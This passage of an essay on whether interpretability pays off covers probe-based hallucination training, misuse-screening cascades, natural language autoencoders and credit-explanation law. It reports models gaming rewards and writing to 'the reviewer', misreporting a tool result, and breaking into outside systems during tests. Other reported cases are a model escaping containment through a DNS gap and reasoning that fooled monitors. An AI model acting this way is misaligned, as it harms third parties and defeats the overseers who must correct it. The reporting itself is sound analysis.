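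Prasad and colleagues paid for that checking once and then taught probes to imitate it. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims in the answers and looked them up. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma has to decide whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Two further probes then judge whether a retraction or correction solved the problem. Gemma receives the reward

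reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma model grades the legibility and relevance of the text. Because the three parts multiply, a correction that satisfies the probe but is unreadable earns very little.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that reduction came from running the monitoring system rather than from better weights. Without the probes running, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 came from the corrections fixing the false claims themselves. The 58% reduction also relied on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. Attaching the monitor to the original model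 and inserting its corrections reduced hallucinations by about 31% without the additional training. A customer would therefore be buying both a model and a monitoring system, and would have to pay to run both.

The saving in training was much larger. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The probes also chose corrections better than Gemma did when the researchers asked it to grade them in writing. With 256 candidates to choose from, the probes' success rate was almost 15 percentage points higher. Gemma's activations apparently contain information about which corrections are good that is missing from its written grades, so a developer could get this kind of advantage only by examining the model's internals.

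The side effects were small. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, although its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The monitor caught only 56% of hallucinations, and 42% of those it caught received a poor correction or none. Gemini supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

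Amodei's warning about training on what interpretability tools show applies here, since a model may learn to satisfy the probes without improving its behaviour. Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not the model in training, so the model cannot raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It would have to write text that misleads the copy but is still readable and relevant. In their experiment, learning to correct mistakes was apparently easier than fooling the probes. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. The researchers accept that this could change with more training, and the test ran for only 360 steps.

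The main experiments don't compare the probes with a small classifier trained on Gemini's labels to read only the text of Gemma's answers. This comparison matters to a frontier developer because the classifier, like the probes, would cost far less to run than Gemini, and it wouldn't need access to the model's internals. Prasad and colleagues argue that probes need less data because the model has already learned the relevant concepts, which is plausible. If that advantage holds up against a well-trained text classifier, and on models much larger than Gemma-3-12B, developers could use interpretability to train models on tasks whose answers are too expensive to check.

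## Whether it cuts the cost of running and repairing models

Prasad and colleagues cut the cost of training by replacing a large checking model with probes. Frontier developers make a similar substitution in their products, where they have to check huge numbers of conversations for misuse. This is the best documented commercial use of model internals so far, because both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on the savings.

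### Why probes are cheap

A developer can look for misuse by running a second language model, trained as a classifier, over every conversation. The classifier has to process the whole text again through its own layers. It does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a small classifier with 4 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion operations per token.

A probe avoids nearly all of this work because the main model has already computed the activations while reading the prompt and writing its answer. A linear probe multiplies the activations a by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

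p(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. The small classifier needs about 21,000 times as many.

On some kinds of text, probes make more mistakes than good classifiers, so developers combine the two in a cascade. The cheap detector screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to the expensive one. If running the expensive classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

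r + f

where r is the cost of the screening stage and f is the share of traffic it passes on. Anthropic has built cascades with and without a probe, which allows an unusually direct comparison with a black-box method. In the version without a probe, a text classifier about a third the size of the main one did the screening and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a cost of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055, or one-eighth as much. Anthropic's own cost estimates give the same ratio.

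| Anthropic's safeguard | Relative computing cost | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of text classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger text classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic emphasises the last row's 40-fold saving over the single larger classifier. Much of that saving came from newer classifiers, software improvements and the general idea of screening, none of which requires access to activations. The eightfold saving better measures the probe's contribution. In Anthropic's tests, the cheaper system was also at least as hard to bypass as the others.

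*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of this safeguard added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the older pair of classifiers in the table still cost that much, the text-only cascade would add about 6.6% and the cascade with a probe about 0.8%. A developer that already had a good text-only cascade could then save about 6% of its basic running costs by adding a probe, which is a lot of money for a company that spends billions on computation. This is a rough estimate that ignores differences between the models being protected.

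The probe did not reduce refusals. The 2025 system refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. The text-only cascade had already lowered that rate to 0.036%, while the version with a probe refused 0.05%, or about 140 more per million queries. Some of those queries probably deserved refusal, since the figures count all refusals and not just mistaken ones. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

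Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied the narrower task of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost of the service. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built a cascade that relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts to a Gemini model. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

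How often a detector wrongly flags a harmless prompt depends heavily on the type of prompt.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The selected probe was much less likely than Flash to flag an innocent question about security. But ordinary prompts are far more common, and the probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 in every million of them, compared with 3,000 for Flash. Sending uncertain cases to a larger model can remove some of these false alarms, which is another reason to use a cascade.

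### How much a developer has to understand

Neither company needed to know much about its model's mechanisms to build these probes. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer at once, so nobody had to find out where the model represents harmful intent. Google DeepMind developed its probes, which read activations instead of text, by trial and error. It trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. It found one of its best designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and test programs automatically.

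The savings still count as a gain from interpretability, because the developer can't get them without reading the model's activations. The activations also appear to contain information that the text classifier misses. Anthropic's probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic gives the probe slightly more than half the weight in the final score for conversations that reach the second stage. But Amodei's argument for opening cautious markets requires knowledge of mechanisms, which probes don't provide. Probes are much better evidence for the view that partial tools are financially worthwhile on their own.

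Better understanding might save more by making the screening stage more accurate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors some of the company's internal training and testing. Activation classifiers check every token the model produces and send anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, even though the screening itself uses little compute.

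If screening uses almost no compute, the overhead is roughly f × m, where f is the share of activity escalated for investigation and m is the compute an investigation uses relative to the activity it examines. If OpenAI escalated 5% of activity, an overhead of 20% would mean that each investigation used about four times as much compute as the activity itself. Making the probe more efficient would then save almost nothing, but halving the number of false alarms could save up to 10% of the monitored compute. A researcher might achieve that by learning why a probe confuses harmless activity with harmful activity, but an engineer might also achieve it by collecting better training examples.

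### Describing a fault in words

Developers also spend money on repairing faults, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are the interpretability tool with the best record here. If h is an activation, D the copy of the model that describes it in words and R the copy that rebuilds it from those words, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(D(h))‖²

A describer that starts as a plain copy of the model produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. After this training, the rebuilt activations capture about 30–40% of the variation in the originals, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

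Unlike probes, these autoencoders take too much compute to run on every token. They write about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and the describer has the same architecture as the model it describes, so explaining one token takes roughly 500 times as much compute as processing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run the tool on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The tool also has to be trained first, and for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. An engineer can justify this much compute to investigate a puzzling fault, but not for routine monitoring.

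One such fault appeared while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very thin evidence, that the user's native language was not English. In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt included the word "vodka", which could have triggered the Russian reply, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

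The model seemed to be inferring the user's "real" language, which suggested that someone might have translated a set of training prompts into English and, by mistake, left the responses in the original languages. The team searched the training data and found matching examples.

A program that identifies languages might also have found this mistake, by scanning the training data for English prompts with foreign-language responses. The scan would cost very little, and an engineer could filter out the legitimate translation requests it turned up. An engineer who saw the model reply in the wrong language would also have good reason to try it. The autoencoder probably saved some guesswork, but it may not have found anything that ordinary debugging would have missed. It would be more valuable for faults whose symptoms don't suggest where to look.

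In another case from the same audit, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool disagreed. The transcript showed that it had misreported the tool's result, but not whether it had set out to deceive the user. The autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and circuit tracing supported this account. Descriptions of deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to hide it. A developer might train the model to report what its tools return whether or not it had meant to deceive, so the diagnosis would save money mainly if that training failed.

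### Tracing a fault to its source

Anthropic has also tested whether the autoencoders help when nobody tells the investigator what the fault is. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The training produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to discover the motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the autoencoders but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

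Agents can try repeatedly, so a success rate of 12–15% is less limiting than it sounds. If attempts are independent, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 16 attempts at a success rate of 13.5%, and about 76 at 3%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The comparison also leaves out the training data, which every developer has for its own model. The researchers had planted the hidden motive by adding invented documents to the pretraining text. When agents could search that text, they often looked up "reward model", the name for the scoring system, and found the documents almost immediately. The autoencoder gave them no additional benefit and was, in the researchers' words, "almost a distraction". But when agents could also search data from the later stages of training, they mostly looked there, which was the wrong place, and the autoencoder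 improved their chances. A developer therefore stands to save most when it has too much data to search and doesn't know where to start.

Goodfire worked on a similar problem with Olmo 3, a language model from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and intermediate versions along with the final weights. Ai2 had trained Olmo on pairs of answers, with one marked as preferred, to make it more useful. This improved its general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem while keeping the other improvements.

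A standard test had already revealed this fault, and a text classifier could have looked for preferred answers that comply with harmful requests. But Goodfire's method also found a change that nobody had thought to test for. Training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but a developer would want the same warning about a serious one. A language model could also read samples of the preference data and list what each pair encourages, but it might miss a small cluster like this one among hundreds of thousands of pairs.

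It is hard to say how much of this success is due to interpretability. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, credits the team's ability to change one part of the training process and compare the result with official versions of Olmo. A frontier developer can do that with its own models. Goodfire also says its method can predict such changes before a full training run. This would probably save the most money, since a developer could correct the data before paying for the run.

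### What internal analysis added after the 2026 incidents

Serious misbehaviour gives a developer much more reason to pay for an explanation. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

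That review, which relied on reading transcripts, missed a fourth incident. After discovering it in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million, about 2%, to Claude for a closer look. This cascade resembled the ones that screen for misuse, but it used only text. The search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Interpretability was not needed to find the incidents, so its value depends on how well it helped explain them.

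Anthropic first explained these as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

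Most of the evidence for the new explanation came from black-box experiments. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried them most, from various points in its transcript after editing what it could see. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual tool outputs from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

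Examining the model's activations added less. According to Anthropic, it "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. Interpretability should have had an advantage here, because the dispute was about whether the model's written reasoning was honest. The interpretability evidence supported the new explanation, but the black-box experiments were probably enough to support it on their own.

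The incidents also exposed a weakness in black-box monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitors concluded that the environment was a simulation and that nobody was being harmed. A probe might be harder to mislead in this way, since it doesn't follow an argument. But nobody has shown that a probe would have caught this case, and other black-box safeguards would have, such as Anthropic's new live monitors, which reliably catch such behaviour.

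Anthropic's pre-release auditing did not reveal that Mythos 5 had a problem this severe, although the company had already used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. Interpretability tools can only read the activations a model computes in situations someone has thought to create, so better tools would not automatically have closed this gap. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where existing evaluations missed new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

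### Repairing a model without knowing the cause

Anthropic searched its models and training data but could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It still made progress on the fault. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. Training against a fault without knowing its cause is trial and error, which developers also use to improve capabilities. It can be a good way to reduce a fault, but 30% is still far too high, and a developer that doesn't know the cause can't be sure what else the new training has changed.

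Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Staff noticed because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that had never mentioned one. They went back to an earlier version and changed the training tasks. Staff had enough evidence from the model's output to make a fairly cheap repair without needing to understand its internals.

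In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that were broken and some that a model could pass by cheating. After the July incidents, it also paused higher-risk training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. In the spring, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, mainly to protect its systems. Understanding its models better would not have removed the need for that move.

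The company suspected that flawed training tasks were contributing to misbehaviour. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems, and none of the production models tested misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment linked the flawed tasks to misbehaviour without showing what had changed inside the model, but that link may be all a developer needs to decide which tasks to remove.

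Interpretability could still make the cleanup cheaper by identifying the tasks responsible, as the autoencoder did with the mistranslated training data. Anthropic had to check its whole collection of tasks because it was adding them faster than its systems could vet them. If a tool had narrowed the search to the most damaging tenth, the company might have avoided part of the freeze. Investigating such misbehaviour is now one of the priorities of Lindsey's team, but Anthropic has not yet published an example of savings on that scale.

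### The price of OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an internal research model that got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. This was the company's second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the earlier pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it wrote that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

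The September pause lasted 11 days, less than a tenth of the four to five months that separated the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Adding the earlier two weeks brings the total to about a sixth to a fifth of that gap. A developer that could avoid such pauses while its rivals could not would gain a modest advantage in release dates.

Longer delays may come from gathering evidence about how a model will behave. In August, OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to look for signs of misalignment and test its safeguards. If researchers could learn from a model's internals whether it was likely to misbehave at a larger scale, they might need fewer of these runs. They can't yet do this reliably with current tools. Interpretability gave only weak evidence about Mythos 5 even after the fact, when Anthropic's researchers had the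 full transcript and knew what they were looking for.

A full explanation of the model's behaviour could have saved only part of the 11-day delay in September. OpenAI already knew how the model had got out. Even if it had known exactly why the model went through the gap in its filters, it would have had to close the gap, because it could not assume that the next model would stay inside an imperfect barrier. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the return to training in terms of stronger containment, which the company attacked with its own strongest models.

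## Whether customers pay for it

Cheaper monitoring can raise a developer's profits even if customers never hear about it, but Amodei's hope for a unique advantage also depends on customers choosing Claude because Anthropic understands it. The best public evidence on why customers choose Claude is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so it is a more careful document than an essay or a product launch. The sale, in November, raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

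### What Anthropic's customers buy

A company might choose Claude because it does the work better, because Anthropic has a reputation for being careful, or because Anthropic can tell it something about what happens inside the model. These reasons are easy to confuse. A bank that says it "trusts" Anthropic may be thinking of how Anthropic stores its data and know nothing about interpretability.

Anthropic makes safety and interpretability part of its public identity and plans to spend money on both, but neither fact shows that interpretability brings in sales. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic links its legal form, the public benefit corporation, to its commitment to safety. That form requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public mission and the interests of people it affects. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes its goal as "reliable, interpretable,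 and steerable AI systems". According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), it also said it would use money raised in May to fund safety and interpretability, among other things.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nearly 2,000 customers each pay at least $1 million a year, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

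Many of these customers could leave quickly. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) calculates that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, and Fried notes that many customers make no multiyear commitment. Rewriting software for a different model takes some effort, but a customer who prefers a rival can start moving work to it without waiting for a contract to expire, so their spending is a fairly good guide to what they want now.

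Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals'. He says that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and also mentions Claude Fable's data retention rules and a possible seasonal dip. This is one commentator's reading, but if he is right, a reputation for safety did not stop customers from looking elsewhere when the models disappointed them.

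It also did not protect Anthropic from pressure on prices. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and would have risen by about $6 billion without these cuts, assuming customers had used the models just as much. Some of the reductions may have passed on lower running costs. Even so, Fried describes an investment in Anthropic as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

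### What a reputation for safety is worth

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and warned that the lead might not last. Those customers care about more than capability. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* lists costs and trust among the measures that matter to them. In *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. As reasons for switching language models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

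That result seems to favour a careful developer, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its leading category would attract companies worried about leaks of their customers' records as well as those worried that the model might deceive their staff. Interpretability could help with deception, but companies usually guard against leaks with encryption and strict rules on data retention.

*Building AI Trust* (2024), by the consulting firm McKinsey, reported that 40% of the companies surveyed considered explainability a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% were working to reduce it. Some of the others may have had no good way to reduce it, which could mean there is unmet demand, but many probably thought other problems deserved the money first. Respondents can tick "explainability" without spending anything on it, and their answers don't show whether they want an explanation of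 the model's internal workings or a chatbot that gives its sources.

A reputation for safety can also advertise a model's power. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, then two months later released Fable, a version with safeguards. Sales figures can't show whether customers who read the warning and bought Fable were attracted by Anthropic's caution, by the suggestion that the model was exceptionally capable, or by both.

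Anthropic also lost a very large customer because of its caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contract protections. Better knowledge of Claude's mechanisms could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what people should be allowed to do with the model.

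Shortly before the prospectus appeared, Anthropic was promoting safeguards that interrupted users less often. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said new models would have 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it.

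This suggests that interpretability could attract customers who have no interest in it. A hospital researcher whose questions about a virus no longer trigger a safeguard has a better product, and doesn't need to know whether the cause was a probe, a text classifier or a change in policy. The published record is less encouraging, because adding a probe made Anthropic's safeguard much cheaper to run but slightly more likely to refuse. To win customers this way, a developer would have to use its knowledge of internals to make safeguards more accurate as well as cheaper.

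### Selling access to the internals

The most direct way to charge for interpretability would be to let customers use the tools themselves. In May 2024, Anthropic gave the public a limited example with Golden Gate Claude, a model altered to fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. It was available free on Anthropic's website for 24 hours as a research demonstration. Many people enjoyed talking to it, but the fixation would make it a poor assistant, and anyone who wanted that behavior could ask for it in a prompt.

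In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a product that gave customers a programming interface to the internals of open Llama models. Customers could search for a feature in plain English, see where it was active in a conversation, and turn it up or down. Their software could also respond when a feature became active, for example by stopping an answer. Customers could do all this without training a sparse autoencoder themselves.

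Ember had two commercial weaknesses. Customers who wanted the most capable model couldn't use it on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, because Goodfire had no access to their weights. Steering with features also had to compete with prompting, which every language model already offered and which *AxBench* found worked better. Goodfire has since put its public emphasis on intentional design and on extracting discoveries from scientific models. Its valuation suggests that investors see a market for some of its work, but selling tools to steer chatbots is no longer its main focus.

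Frontier developers generally use their interpretability tools to improve their products rather than selling the tools themselves. A company that buys Gemini, for example, benefits from Google's misuse probes but doesn't receive the probes' scores. Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some smaller models, Gemma and gpt-oss, which anyone can study for free. A customer who needs to see activations can therefore choose a less capable open model and hire someone to examine it. That option limits what a frontier developer could charge for access to its own models' activations.

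Developers also have a reason to refuse access to the internals of their best models. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Activations contain much more information than that reasoning, and rivals could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. A product that revealed Claude's internals might attract the customers Anthropic is trying to exclude.

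A narrower product would avoid this problem. Prasad and colleagues' probes estimated whether each factual claim in an answer was false, and a developer could sell those estimates without releasing any activations. A law firm could check a few hundred flagged claims against its own library and decide whether the estimates were worth paying for. They would be useful as warnings but wouldn't explain why the model made a mistake. The firm would also compare them with the results of ordinary fact-checking software, which works on any developer's model.

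### What a lender has to explain

Amodei's mortgage example is more promising, because the law creates demand for explanations. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and national origin, and entitles people to know why a lender refused them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. A lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

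A lender does not meet this standard by telling applicants that their score was too low or by citing its internal policy. The official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason. But the commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so a notice can simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

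So the law requires lenders to list the right factors, which is far less than explaining how the model works. Amodei's statement that the law keeps opaque models out of such decisions is true when a lender can't identify the real reasons for a model's output, but it doesn't apply to every model that is too complicated for a person to follow. A lender may be able to find out which inputs mattered without tracing the whole calculation.

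In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a decision. It also said that lenders who use a separate method to explain a model's decision afterward must be able to verify that the explanation is accurate. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025, but lenders' basic duty comes from the Act itself, which treats a statement of reasons as adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the decision.

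European law requires companies to disclose a little more about the decision process. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that people in this position can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

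The court also ruled that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand either. It suggested that telling customers how much the result would have changed if their data had been different might be enough. If a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. From 20 November 2026, a newer EU directive on consumer credit also gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, except for mortgages.

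By this reasoning, even a complete, correct circuit diagram would be a bad answer to a customer's request. Someone would have to reduce it to a few sentences about income, debts or missed payments, which a lender may be able to write without the diagram.

### One refusal, explained three ways

Maria, an invented applicant, wants a mortgage. Her debts are large for her income and she started her job four months ago, but she has a good payment record and a reasonable deposit.

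Her lender could use a scorecard that awards points for each factor, and approve anyone with at least 600. The commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Maria's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
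| Payment record | 165 | 170 | 5 |
| Debt in relation to income | 95 | 160 | 65 |
| Time in current job | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| Size of deposit | 185 | 180 | −5 |
| Total | 505 | 605 | 100 |

The notice would list debt relative to income and length of employment. Those are the true reasons, since the scorecard contains nothing else, and producing them takes almost no work. The lender can also tell Maria that she would have passed if she had scored average points on both factors, but not if she had done so on only one. This is the sort of information the EU court had in mind.

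Suppose the lender instead uses a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of factors to predict the chance that a borrower will default. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 8%. For simplicity, assume that Maria differs from a typical successful applicant only in her debts and her new job. The lender runs the model on four versions of her application.

| Debt | Job | Predicted chance of default |
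|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 4% |
| High | Typical | 7% |
| Typical | New | 5% |
| High | New | 12% |

A popular attribution method, the Shapley value, divides the difference between 12% and 4% among the factors. It adds them one at a time in every possible order and averages each factor's effect:

debt = ½[(7 − 4) + (12 − 5)] = 5 percentage points

job = ½[(5 − 4) + (12 − 7)] = 3 percentage points

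The notice would list the same two reasons as before, but this time Maria could have passed by changing either one, because the model scores the combination as much riskier than the separate parts. The lender learned this through a black-box method, changing inputs and observing outputs.

A weakness of this method is that its results depend on the comparison group. If the lender had compared Maria with people whose debts were as high as hers, it would have assigned no points to her debt and 5 to her job. With hundreds of related factors, it would also have to test many combinations that no real applicant has, such as a high salary with no employer. A lender therefore has to justify its comparison group and check that the reported factors drive the decision. This takes skill, but a lender that does it well can meet the legal standard without examining the model's internals.

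Suppose the lender gives Maria's whole file, including payslips and a covering letter, to a large language model, which recommends a refusal. Researchers with access to the model's activations might find features for heavy debt and recent employment that activate a feature for risky borrowers, which makes a refusal more likely. They could then suppress the debt feature and see whether the recommendation changed, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas features.

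If this account were complete, the lender could use it to write an accurate notice, but the notice would be the same as before, listing debt and length of employment. The lender also needs reasons for every applicant it refuses. Circuit tracing succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the lender would have no good account of about 7,500 refusals in every 10,000. Natural language autoencoders can describe activations in more cases, but the lender would have a legal problem if they invented a reason that ended up in a refusal notice.

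Of the three explanations, the scorecard's satisfies the law most easily, the attribution can satisfy it after careful checking, and the account of features is not yet dependable enough. Looking inside the language model could still help the lender's own staff by revealing an inference that nobody expected the model to make. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model seemed to infer from very thin evidence that English was not a user's native language. If a lending model did this with Maria's letter and treated her as a worse risk, the lender might be discriminating by national origin.

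An auditor could test for that from outside by rewriting the letter and running the application again, but would first have to suspect the letter's wording. A tool that reads activations might reveal the inference without a specific suspicion, which is an advantage over black-box testing. The lender would need the tool only for a sample of cases rather than every refusal, which suits a tool that is expensive to run and sometimes wrong.

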